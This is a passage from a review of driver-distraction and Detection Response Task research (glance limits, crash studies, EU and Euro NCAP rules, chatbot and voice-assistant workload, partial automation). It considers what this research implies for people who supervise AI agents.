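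Young argued that a long glance may be a sign that the device has captured the driver's attention. If nothing interrupts, the driver may keep looking without realising how much time has passed. Young wanted a separate test of whether people notice and respond to events while using the device, rather than a stricter limit on glances, which he did not think would solve the problem. The DRT is one candidate for such a test.

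NHTSA left its criteria unchanged, though it agreed that a task with one glance of 3 to 6 seconds could pass and that its criterion for long glances "does not completely resolve this issue". It still considered that criterion a step forward because the Alliance's guidelines had nothing like it. It also acknowledged that its tests do not screen out tasks that demand intense thought for a short time.

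The gap may be more serious for supervisors than for drivers. A driver has little reason to keep looking at the radio once it is on the right station, but an operator who spots something odd in a switching plan has good reason to keep reading.

### What crash studies found

The best evidence on glances and crashes comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and record everyday driving. The 100-Car Study followed 241 drivers in the United States for more than a year and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared these events with 20,000 six-second samples of ordinary driving, 5,000 of which had glance data.

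They reported their results as odds ratios. In an invented example, drivers looked away for more than 2 seconds in 20 of 100 crashes and in 10 of 100 ordinary samples. The odds are 20 to 80 for the crashes and 10 to 90 for the ordinary samples, so the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that looking away made no difference.

In the real-world data, looking away for more than 2 seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, while shorter times did not raise it significantly. Driving-related glances, such as checking a mirror, were associated with a lower risk than normal (odds ratio 0.45). Klauer and colleagues attributed this to the general alertness of drivers who check their mirrors.

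Near-crashes outnumbered crashes by nine to one, so these results are mainly about close calls. They may also exaggerate the effect of looking away, because people who do it often may take other risks too. To address this, a later analysis of the same data, published by NHTSA, compared each driver's crashes and near-crashes with the same driver's uneventful trips. The odds ratio was 1.6 for looking away for 2 seconds or more out of 6, and 1.3 for 3 seconds or more out of 15. The effect was smaller than in the original comparison but still statistically significant.

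Klauer and colleagues added up all the time a driver spent looking away within a few seconds, whether in one glance or several. NHTSA's criteria apply the 2-second limit to each glance, so the limit does not follow directly from this research. A driver might look at a screen eight times for 1.5 seconds each, looking at the road for 1.5 seconds between glances. The task would pass because the glances total 12 seconds and none is longer than 2. Yet the driver would be looking away for 3 seconds out of every 6, which is more than the amount that doubled the risk in the 100-Car Study.

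*Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) examined one type of accident, running into the car ahead. It used recordings from SHRP 2, a later US naturalistic study, to compare crashes and near-crashes with similar stretches of uneventful driving. In most of the crashes, the glance involved was shorter than 2 seconds. Typically, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close and looked back too late to avoid a collision. The danger came from the combination of the glance's length and how fast the gap shrank during it.

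Each long glance may still be riskier than a short one, but long glances are rare, so the many short ones can account for most of the crashes. A driver is therefore not safe just because they never look away for more than 2 seconds. Victor and colleagues considered a glance perfectly safe only if the driver had left enough margin for a sudden change in the situation. The same is probably true of people supervising AI agents, although how quickly things can go wrong depends on the agent and what it controls.

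### Do long glances or total time predict crashes better?

Several carmakers and suppliers argued in comments on the draft guidelines that NHTSA should pay more attention to single long glances and less to total time. Research on the 100-Car data was also starting to focus on long glances. For example, *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* (Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan, 2012) compared 24 ways of predicting crashes and near-crashes from the length, history and location of drivers' glances. Young cites this study and the SHRP 2 analysis as evidence that the length of glances matters more than the total time drivers look away from the road during a task.

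In the SHRP 2 data, the best single predictor of risk that Victor and colleagues found was the share of time that drivers spent looking away between 3 seconds and 1 second before the crash, or before the closest approach in a near-crash. This worked much better than the length of the longest glance. They predicted risk best by combining this share with the mean length of glances over the last 12 seconds and an estimate of how uncertain the driver had become about the traffic. They concluded that no single measure fully accounts for the risk.

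Dashboard designers cannot know when the car ahead will brake, so they can influence only how long the glances are and how many a task needs. Longer glances are riskier because more can change while the driver is looking away. More glances also add risk, because each is another chance to be looking away at the wrong moment, but this is hard to detect in a study of the last few seconds before a crash. Suppose that each glance at a screen carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. A task that takes twelve glances is then about twelve times as dangerous as a task that takes one, but recordings of the final seconds could look identical for both.

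The crash studies give good reason to limit long glances, but they do not show that total eyes-off-road time is irrelevant. NHTSA suspected that both were harmful, which still seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. It pointed out that it did not have to decide which was worse, because its test could limit both.

Where drivers look does not fully explain their risk either. In the SHRP 2 data, texting had an odds ratio of 5.6, while talking or listening on a phone had one of 0.1, which suggests that phone calls greatly reduced the risk. The share of time drivers spent looking away around the start of the event explained neither result. The estimate for phone calls is very imprecise (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.7) and applies only to rear-end collisions.

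Victor and colleagues warned that phone calls might still be harmful in situations that require planning, making decisions or overriding a habit. Drivers brake almost automatically when the car ahead looms larger, but they might fail to notice a red light while deep in conversation. Judging an agent's plan is much more like noticing the red light. The apparent safety of phone calls is therefore no reason to assume that a supervisor can safely talk to an agent while doing other critical work.

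### What the rules require now

The 2013 US guidelines are still voluntary and cover only equipment that comes with the car. In December 2016, NHTSA proposed a second set for phones and other portable or add-on devices, but it appears never to have issued a final version. It also seems to have set no limit for voice controls, despite commissioning DRT research on them. The limits would not cover an AI agent that drivers talked to.

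The European Union instead requires cars to monitor their drivers. Every new car, truck and bus sold there since 7 July 2026 must have a distraction warning system, according to *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (Norman, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the system must warn drivers who look down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more. Between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, it may wait 6 seconds. Manufacturers can add up to 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

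The rule covers only looks more than 30 degrees below eye level, for example at a phone in the lap, so the car need not warn a driver who stares out of a side window. It also sets no limit on repeated glances, so a driver could look down for 3 seconds, up for 1 and down for another 3 without setting off the alarm. Drivers can turn the warnings off, but they come back on the next time the car starts.

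Other countries may follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a United Nations forum voted 35 to none in March 2026 to adopt a regulation based on the EU rule. The regulation is expected to take effect on 20 October.

Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings for new cars are voluntary for manufacturers, goes further by rewarding systems that detect repeated glances as well as long ones. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds, and a short distraction as glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

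| Source of the limit | What it judges | Single look away | Repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA guidelines | A task, before the car goes on sale | Mean of 2 s at most; up to 15% of glances may be longer than 2 s | 12 s in total per task |
| EU rule, 50 km/h or more | The driver, on the road | Warning after 3.5 s | No limit |
| EU rule, from 20 km/h | The driver, on the road | Warning after 6 s | No limit |
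| Euro NCAP | The driver, on the road | Distraction at 3 to 4 s | Distraction at 10 s within 30 s |

The European limits on a single look are longer than NHTSA's, but this doesn't mean European regulators think 3 seconds is safe, because the limits serve different purposes. NHTSA's criteria help a manufacturer decide whether to offer a task at all, so a strict limit doesn't bother the driver on the road. A warning system interrupts people as they drive, and one that went off after every 2-second glance would soon be unbearable. Even with the present limits, the beeping annoys car testers, according to the German broadcaster n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026). An employer using AI agents would also have to choose between testing the agent's display before anyone uses it and monitoring the supervisor's eyes during work. A limit that suits one of these purposes would probably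 not suit the other.

Euro NCAP also considers why the driver looked away. It awards points to cars that warn drivers who look at a phone or the central screen, but not for warning those who check a mirror or the instruments. For those glances, a car earns points only by making its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive while the driver looks away. This fits the 100-Car finding that mirror checks are associated with lower risk. The distinction would be harder to make in divided supervision, because looking at the agent's plan is a safety check that also takes the operator's eyes off the network.

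Under the same protocol, a run of short glances ends only when the driver has watched the road long enough to take in the situation fully. NHTSA's criteria have no such condition, since they count only the time spent looking away. A supervisor may need this condition more than a driver does. Someone who looks up from a dashboard can usually see at once whether the car ahead is braking, but the grid operator, after a minute with a switching plan, may have to compare several readings before noticing that the voltage has begun to sag.

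## What has the Detection Response Task found when people work with AI?

People respond to DRT signals more slowly, or miss more of them, when they use an AI assistant alongside another task. Researchers have found this at a desk with a chatbot and on the road with voice assistants. In all these studies, people asked the AI for help, gave it simple commands or chatted with it. No published study appears to have used the DRT with people supervising AI agents that plan and act on their own. The nearest equivalent is an experiment with simulated drones.

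### Students reading code with a chatbot

The best evidence from desk work is the study by White and colleagues, which tested AI assistance rather than supervision of AI. Twenty programming students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of them, the students could also ask Google's chatbot Gemini anything, in a browser window on a second screen. After several minutes of reading, they lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions about the code, which they could still see. During the reading and the quiz, they did the tactile DRT, with a vibrator on the shoulder or arm and the button on the thumb of their weaker hand.

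Each student worked both with and without Gemini, and each piece of code appeared equally often in the two conditions. Differences between quick and slow students, or between easy and hard code, should therefore cancel out.

The analysis covered 8,048 responses. Response times were 11.2% longer in the Gemini condition than without it. The gap was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. Students missed an average of 7% of signals in the Gemini condition and 3% in the other.

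The students did not report this extra load. After each quiz, they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire and rated the task's difficulty, and neither rating differed significantly between the conditions. Their quiz scores did not differ significantly either, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without.

The slowdown was about the same for short pieces of code (8.9%) and long ones (9.5%). It was larger for medium ones (15.2%), but only because students without Gemini responded unusually quickly on those. Experience with Java made no detectable difference, although 20 students are too few to rule one out.

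White and colleagues argue that the chatbot adds a second task, because students have to write prompts, read long answers and check them against the code. This fits most of the students, who said they used Gemini for an overview and then compared it with their own reading of the code. It fits less well for the quarter or so who let Gemini's explanations replace their own reading, including one who "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". These students' load may have come from Gemini's prose, which another student called excessive and incomprehensible.

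### How far to trust the 11 percent

Typing can delay a button press, so the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. These made up 2.6% of the data, but keeping them would have raised the slowdown from 11.2% to 13.5%. Scrolling, clicking and pasting may still have slowed some of the remaining responses, and students with Gemini had an extra window in which to do them. The quiz is the best evidence that hand use does not explain the whole slowdown, because students used their hands in the same way in both conditions during the quiz and still responded more slowly after using Gemini.

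The second screen may also have added to the load, because students had to find their place again each time they returned to the code. An assistant inside the code editor might demand less attention. Half of the students said they never or rarely used language models, so some of the load may have come from inexperience.

The statistical result is less certain than it looks. White and colleagues report a probability below 1 in 1,000 of finding such a large difference if Gemini had no effect. But the 8,048 responses came from only 20 people, so they are not independent. As they describe it, their model gave each student and each piece of code a separate average response time (random intercepts), but assumed that Gemini slowed every student by the same proportion. If Gemini slowed some students much more than others, the model would understate the uncertainty about Gemini's effect on students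 in general.

A simpler test would use a single figure for how much Gemini slowed each student. With 20 students and an average slowdown of 11.2%, the p-value would be below 0.001 only if the standard deviation of the individual slowdowns was less than about 13 percentage points, and below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it was less than about 24 points. White and colleagues do not report the individual slowdowns, but their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 17% for the average. That is wide for so many responses, so their analysis may have allowed for more variation between students than its description suggests. The slowdown is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

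It is less clear whether the extra load was bad. Students answered all four questions correctly on about half of the tasks, which left Gemini little room to improve their scores. White and colleagues accept that a higher load can mean deeper engagement, and that a harder quiz might have shown a benefit. The DRT also measures load from moment to moment, not the total effort a task takes. An assistant that raised the load by 11% but halved the reading time would reduce total effort. This study was unlikely to detect such a reduction, because students had to spend at least two and a half minutes on even the shortest code.

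### Voice assistants before language models

Researchers were studying voice assistants in cars well before today's chatbots. In *The Smartphone and the Driver’s Cognitive Workload*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2015) tested Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana on suburban roads. Drivers used the assistants to make calls, choose music and send text messages. Their load while doing so was not systematically different from their load during the operation span task (OSPAN), a deliberately difficult task in which people judge whether sums are correct while memorising a list of words. Google's assistant was less demanding than the other two, and the differences were associated with how many errors the assistants made, how long they took and how complex they were to use.

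Errors seem to be an important source of load. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's earlier work, which used a scale where driving alone scores 1 and driving while doing OSPAN scores 5. A simulated messaging system with perfect speech recognition scored 3. Siri scored more than 4, even though a researcher activated it so that drivers never had to touch or look at the phone. It sometimes responded differently to seemingly identical commands, and drivers who made a mistake in a message had to start again. Replacing a synthetic voice with a human one made no systematic difference. If the same applies to AI agents, making them more reliable would reduce the load on supervisors more than making them sound natural.

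The 2016 study tested the built-in voice systems of ten car models with 257 drivers aged 21 to 70. The drivers did the head-mounted DRT while making calls and tuning the radio by voice, took the car home for five days to practise, and then came back for a second test. Practice shortened their response times while using the system by 9.0%, but these were still 41.8% longer than when they were only driving, and their hit rate was 8.5% lower. Systems that were hard to use on the first day remained relatively hard after practice, though the drivers had completed only about 22 voice tasks on average during the five days and were not experts.

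The load also varied widely between cars, from 2.37 on the five-point scale for a Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 for a Mazda 6. Voice control therefore has no single level of load, and AI agents probably don't either. The oldest drivers responded 18.2% more slowly than the youngest when only driving, and 29.7% more slowly when using the voice system.

Drivers' responses remained significantly slower for up to 27 seconds after they finished a voice task. In the smartphone study, Strayer and colleagues found that the effect lasted up to 20 seconds. Such an after-effect could explain part of the slowdown in the programming students' quiz, which lasted two to three minutes at most. White and colleagues offer another explanation, that students who had relied on Gemini understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer the questions. The timing of the slowdown could distinguish the two explanations,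 because an after-effect should fade within the first half-minute, while poor understanding should slow responses throughout.

An after-effect would also matter to the grid operator, who, having just approved a switching plan, may be looking at the network display again without yet giving it full attention.

### A language model in the car

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Live, a version of Gemini that holds spoken conversations. They recruited 32 drivers in Maryland, aiming for 24 with usable data. The drivers did the tactile DRT on public roads while following directions on a navigation display. The baseline was these tasks alone. In the other conditions, the drivers also made hands-free phone calls, talked to Gemini or did OSPAN. Google funded the study, helped conceive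 it and had a say in the decision to publish. Two of the five authors work at Google.

| Task while driving | Missed signals | Mean glance at the car's screen | Median rating of mental demand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation display only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 1.0 |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 1.0 |
| Gemini, one question and answer | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 1.0 (both Gemini tasks) |
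| Gemini, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 1.0 (both Gemini tasks) |
| OSPAN | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 4.5 |

By this measure, talking to Gemini was about as demanding as talking on the phone. Longer conversations did not increase the load, at least over the first 14 exchanges or six minutes. Drivers took their shortest looks at the screen during OSPAN, the task that caused the most misses.

Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the safe use of such assistants in cars. They argue that Gemini is no more demanding than a hands-free call, and that studies of everyday driving have not linked hands-free calls with more crashes. But a small study can miss a real difference, and the researchers themselves say that the DRT is poor at distinguishing between tasks with moderate loads.

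The baseline is also odd because drivers missed more than a quarter of the signals even when they were only following the navigation display, whereas the silent drivers in Tillman and colleagues' simulator missed none. The vibrator sat on the collarbone, sometimes over clothing, so drivers may not have felt some of the signals in a moving car. With so many misses, response times mean little on their own. They rose from 886 milliseconds with the navigation display to 989 in the longer conversations with Gemini, an increase of 11.6%. This is close to the programming students' 11.2%, but the students missed only 7% of signals with Gemini, so the two figures do not indicate the same load.

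Gemini seems less demanding than the assistants of 2015, which were about as demanding as OSPAN. Language models may well have made voice assistants easier to use, but the tasks also differed. The earlier drivers had to get a particular song or phone number from the system, while Gemini's users could talk about anything they liked and did not have to catch its mistakes. Because of this difference in tasks, the comparison with a phone call doesn't extend to an operator who discusses a switching plan with an agent and has to decide whether the plan is safe.

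### Drones and infantry squads

*Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) is the closest that DRT research has come to studying the supervision of several agents. In two one-hour sessions, 46 people looked after three, five or seven simulated drones that flew around a screen and used up a full tank of fuel in 20 seconds. People could check a drone's fuel by pointing at it with the mouse, but could refuel it only when the tank was less than a quarter full, which gave them about five seconds before it crashed. They responded to the DRT's vibrations with a foot pedal, so the test didn't interfere with using the mouse.

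Response times and misses both increased with the number of drones, so an adapted DRT can detect the difference between a lighter and a heavier version of the same job. This is useful evidence for dedicated supervision because the drones were the primary task, and the ISO standard excludes the demands of the primary task. People also responded faster in the second session, as they became more skilled.

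Boehm and colleagues then tried to predict individual DRT responses from what had happened in the previous few seconds. Single events, such as a crash, predicted little. Predictions improved when the researchers included how often people were checking fuel levels and how close the whole fleet was to running out. They concluded that load rises and falls within seconds, so an average over a two-minute run can hide short peaks. A supervisor's average load could look manageable even if several agents had requested decisions at the same moment.

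But the drones were much simpler than AI agents. They flew in straight lines, bounced off the edges of the screen and made no plans. People had to remember which drone needed fuel and find it in time, but never had to judge whether a drone was about to make a mistake. The experiment therefore measured the load of keeping track of several things, but not of checking an agent's reasoning.

An infantry squad leader also has to keep track of several things at once, directing six or seven soldiers while taking orders by radio, reading a map and watching for changes. Remigereau, Darses and colleagues (2024), in *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, built a computer simulation of this work, based on 27 interviews and 32 hours of filmed training. Its four tasks are spotting changes on a map, working out directions, recalling code words heard over the radio and making tactical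 decisions. The DRT and the NASA-TLX both indicated that the harder versions of the tasks increased the load.

The simulation met the researchers' standards for validity when people did several tasks at once, but not when they did one at a time. Remigereau and colleagues suggest that the ability to multitask may be separate from skill at the individual tasks. If so, testing an operator on the network display and the agent separately would not show how well they handle both together.

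Innes and colleagues (2021), whom White and colleagues cite, took the DRT further from vehicles by applying it to other mental tasks and to online testing, which could make it easier to test larger numbers of office workers. *Response time and eye tracking datasets for activities demanding varying cognitive load* (Pillai, Ayare and colleagues, 2020) provides data from 28 people who did memory tasks at a desk, with and without the DRT. The data include NASA-TLX ratings of how much load participants felt, so researchers can check how closely those ratings follow response times when no AI is involved.

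### Do people notice the extra load?

The programming students and the drivers who talked to Gemini both did worse on the DRT without reporting more mental demand. White and colleagues think people don't notice the work of writing prompts, evaluating answers and switching between windows because chatbots are designed to feel effortless. They cite a related finding by Yu and colleagues (2026), whose participants expected AI to make tasks significantly faster, though it made no difference to how long the tasks took.

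But self-reports sometimes detect the same demands as the DRT. When Strayer and colleagues' 257 drivers used their cars' voice systems, their NASA-TLX ratings rose along with their response times. Boehm and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ratings were slightly more sensitive than the DRT to differences between tasks done while driving. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes an experiment by Mehler and colleagues in which drivers rated voice controls as more demanding than manual ones, even though they looked away from the road less when using voice controls.

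One possible explanation is that people notice large increases in load but not moderate ones. The car voice systems slowed responses by 41.8%, nearly four times as much as Gemini slowed the students. In Monk and colleagues' study, too, ratings distinguished OSPAN from the easier tasks, but did not distinguish the easier tasks from one another. Or people may notice frustration rather than load. The existing studies cannot separate these explanations, because the older voice systems that caused the largest slowdowns were also the most awkward to use. An AI agent that was easy to use but required a great deal of thought would be a better test.

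A third explanation is that the ratings could easily have missed a small difference, because the students completed only 120 sets of them, compared with 8,048 valid responses to the DRT. The students also rated each task after the quiz, which may have blurred their memory of the reading. The results show no significant change in how hard the work felt, but that doesn't establish that it felt the same. Despite the study's title, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, they also don't show that the students found the work easier with Gemini.

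Other researchers have tried to estimate load without questioning or interrupting people. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 34 finance professionals value a company with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and estimated their load from the text of the conversations. The researchers separated the difficulty of the task from "extraneous" load, which comes from how information is presented, such as in a disorganised or rambling answer. People who used more of the AI's content produced better work. Higher extraneous load went with worse work, and this link was about three times as strong as the link for task difficulty. The strongest predictor of a decline in quality was the AI switching to a different part of the task.

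The quality of the work varied enough in this study to show a link with load, unlike in the programming quiz. But Lepine and colleagues call their scores proxies, not direct measurements of what people experienced. The link also may not be causal, because someone who doesn't understand the task may both have a muddled conversation and write a poor report. Extraneous load was linked to a larger drop in quality among less experienced professionals, whereas Java experience made no detectable difference to the students' slowdown. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns the quality of the finished work and the second concerns the load during it.

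Body sensors are another option. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used a chest strap, an eye tracker, motion sensors and a microphone to estimate the load on people supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The estimates came from machine-learning models trained to match the load that a separate computer model had calculated for each moment of the task. This method could track a supervisor's load continuously without adding another button to press. But one person may find the same task much more demanding than another does, so the sensors would still need checking against something the supervisors themselves do, such as the DRT.

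## Does a slow response mean too much work or too little?

Boredom and drowsiness slow people's responses to the DRT, just as overload does. This makes a slow response hard to interpret when someone is watching a mostly reliable AI agent, because that person could plausibly have too much to do or too little. The closest case researchers have studied in detail is the partly automated car, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

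### Biondi's argument

Francesco Biondi, who studies human factors at the University of Windsor in Canada, set out the problem in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2024). The argument has three premises:

- Overload slows responses, which is the effect the DRT exists to detect.
- Underload and drowsiness slow responses too. Much of the evidence comes from an older test, the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people respond to signals 2 to 10 seconds apart, usually for 10 minutes, and do nothing else. People with daytime sleepiness respond more slowly and less accurately than others, and night drivers slow down as they get drowsier in the early hours.
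- Both tests record only whether and how fast a person responded, not the reason for a delay.

A slow or missed response therefore cannot show by itself whether someone has too much to do or too little, but the context often can. The programming students had to deal with Gemini as well as the code, so overload was the likely explanation.

Context is less helpful for interpreting a slow response when a machine does part of a job and a person remains responsible for the result. Handing over the steering removes work, but monitoring it adds some, and either effect could be larger. Biondi warns that researchers who rely on the DRT here will tend to find whichever state, overload or underload, their theory led them to expect.

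### The inverted U

Biondi illustrates the argument with a curve in the shape of an upside-down U. Performance is poor when workload is very low, best when it is moderate and poor again when it is very high. On this curve, any DRT score worse than the best could mean either too little work or too much.

The curve is often called the Yerkes–Dodson law, but it is a weak law. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. The mice learned fastest with moderate shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the boxes were easy to tell apart, they learned faster with stronger shocks. The experiment was about arousal, and later researchers replaced arousal with workload, which is a different thing. Without a separate measure of arousal or workload, a researcher can place any slow response on either side of the curve, so the curve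 fits every result and therefore can't predict any. Biondi uses it only as a visual aid.

The curve also puts boredom and strain at opposite ends of a single scale, but someone who has to watch for rare mistakes may feel both at once.

### Why people get worse at watching

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators in the 1940s, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in such tasks happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. The decrement is most likely when the task demands little and the events are rare. Both conditions hold in a partly automated car, which in one analysis needed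 the driver to act only once every 150 to 250 miles.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think watching is boring, so people's minds wander. Others think it is hard work, because staying ready for something that almost never happens uses up attention faster than it recovers. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews took the second view in their 2008 paper *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

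Both accounts predict that the grid operator, after three quiet weeks with the agent, will miss more bad plans and respond more slowly to the DRT late in a shift than early on. But the remedies differ. Extra tasks, such as working out a switching plan before seeing the agent's version, would help a bored operator but make things worse for a drained one, who needs a rest. A bored operator should also recover quickly once an alarm sounds, whereas a drained one may not.

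Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found evidence for both accounts. As their participants monitored a partly automated car, they became slower to respond, detected fewer hazards and reported stress. Their performance declined less when they occasionally did a task unrelated to driving than when they did a driving-related task or no extra task. If boredom were the whole explanation, the driving-related task should probably have helped too. But it is also hard to see why an extra task would help if the only problem were drained attention, unless the task worked as a break from watching.

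### Opposite readings of the same slowdown

In *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), 71 people drove up to four partly automated cars on two motorways in Utah, for about 20 minutes at a time. They responded to the DRT in 474 milliseconds on average when they drove manually and 486 when the automation was on. The researchers concluded that people paid slightly more attention to the road when the car was driving.

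A 2023 study by Biondi and colleagues used the same four car models and divided the driving into eight successive periods. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that response times did not differ overall between manual and automated driving, but rose faster over time with the automation on. Biondi's team interpreted the faster rise as a vigilance decrement, caused by drivers having too little to do.

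The two studies very probably analysed the same drives, since each had 71 drivers, 25 of them women, and Strayer was an author of both. Both conclusions could be true, because drivers might start out more attentive with the automation on and then lose concentration faster. But response times alone do not establish either. Biondi acknowledges that the 2023 team chose its interpretation to fit existing research on automation.

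Other teams have disagreed in the same way. Stapel and colleagues (2019) tested 16 drivers on the road, found slower DRT responses with automation and concluded that monitoring a car takes more mental effort than driving it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) put 48 people in a simulator for an hour. Those with automation became slower to respond after 40 minutes, which the researchers attributed to drowsiness. Their interpretation was better supported than most, because they also recorded brain activity typical of relaxation.

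### What changed with practice

If people slow down because automation is unfamiliar, practice should reduce the effect. If they slow down because it is boring, practice might make it worse. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, tested 30 drivers who had never used partial automation, lent them a car for six to eight weeks of commuting, and then tested them again. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, give the full results, including these mean response times:

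| Road | Test | Manual driving | Automation on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Before practice | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight | After practice | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Winding | Before practice | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Winding | After practice | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

The slowdown was largest when the drivers were new to automation and presumably least bored by it, which supports the view that watching an unfamiliar system is demanding. Practice more than halved the slowdown on the straight road but made almost no difference on the winding road, perhaps because the drivers still had to watch the car closely on bends. The analysis assumed that automation slowed every driver by the same amount, so its very low p-values make the results look more certain than they are, as in the Gemini study.

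The researchers interpreted the faster responses on the straight road as a sign that drivers were now paying less attention to driving. If they were right, an improved DRT score could be a bad sign. If the grid operator's responses sped up over the first two months with an agent, checking plans might have become easier, or the operator might have stopped checking them properly.

Cameras recorded the drivers during their weeks of commuting. The drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. It did not make them more fidgety or tired than manual driving did. As the weeks passed, they did more things unrelated to driving, both with and without automation. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* points out that videos of people asleep in self-driving cars do not show whether the same people would have fallen asleep at the wheel of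 an ordinary car.

The same uncertainty would affect studies of AI agents at work. An operator who gives the agent the routine jobs and keeps the difficult ones will have more quiet periods while supervising. Responses in those periods might be slow because the work is routine, not because an agent is doing it.

### What the studies say together

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies of partly automated driving, with 1,482 participants. They expressed differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Across all measures, mental workload was 0.04 higher in manual driving, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 lower to 0.15 higher. Behavioural measures, nearly all of them DRT response times, suggested a slightly higher load with automation (0.13). Questionnaires suggested a higher load in manual driving (0.23), but the difference was not significant. There were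 also signs that studies finding no difference had gone unpublished.

Vasta and Biondi conclude that manual and partly automated driving probably impose similar workloads. That may be true on average, but the average difference could also be near zero because some drivers have too much to do and others too little. In Stapel and colleagues' study, for example, only drivers experienced with automation rated it as less work than manual driving.

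The quality of the automation also seems to matter. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said that Autopilot, the company's established motorway system, made driving less work, but that the unfinished Full Self-Driving Beta made it more work because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. Similarly, slow responses from someone supervising an unreliable new agent may be more likely to mean overload, while the same responses a year later, from an experienced supervisor with a better agent, may be more likely to mean boredom. This fits Biondi's recommendation to interpret the scores in light of the person's experience and the nature of the task. Biondi also recommends looking for additional evidence that could prove the favoured explanation wrong.

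### Could the DRT keep a bored supervisor awake?

A supervisor doing the DRT would press the button about 900 times an hour. The grid operator might otherwise have nothing to do in that hour. The test could therefore relieve the boredom it was supposed to detect, and the operator would seem more alert than on an ordinary day.

Some evidence makes this plausible. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes an experiment with a partly automated car. Drivers who received conversational prompts took over more promptly than drivers who received none, even when the prompts had nothing to do with driving. A buzz on the shoulder is less engaging than a conversation, but it comes far more often.

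The signals clearly do not keep people fully alert. Sleepy people respond slowly to the psychomotor vigilance task even though it consists only of signals, and the drivers in Biondi's 2023 study responded more slowly over time despite a signal every few seconds. They might have lost concentration even faster without the DRT, but response times cannot show this because they are recorded only when the DRT is on.

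A direct test would need some other measure of alertness. Two groups could watch a reliable agent for an hour, one with the DRT and one without, while researchers planted a few mistakes in the agent's plans. If the DRT group caught more of them, the signals would probably be keeping people alert. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, since the DRT also takes some attention away from the plans, and the two effects could cancel out.

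### Telling overload from underload

In their 2020 study, Strayer and colleagues predicted how each of their measures would change if automation left drivers under-aroused or over-aroused. One measure was alpha power, the strength of brain waves at 8 to 12 cycles per second, recorded with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Alpha waves are strongest when people close their eyes and weaken when they look at something attentively.

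| Measure | If arousal is too low | If arousal is too high | Result with automation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRT response time | Slower | Slower | Slower (474 to 486 ms) |
| DRT hit rate | Lower | Lower | Lower (96% to 95%) |
| Alpha power | Higher | Lower | Lower (2.35 to 2.24) |
| Heart rate | Lower | Higher | No significant change |
| Heart rate variability | Higher | Lower | No significant change |
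| Nervousness, rated 1 to 5 | Lower | Higher | Higher (1.68 to 1.86) |

The two DRT measures could not distinguish the states even in theory. Of the other four measures, two suggested higher arousal and two showed no effect. The change in alpha power was barely significant and explained about 0.1% of the variation. So the best evidence that the drivers were not bored was that they said they felt more nervous. A researcher also sat in the passenger seat, which may have kept them alert.

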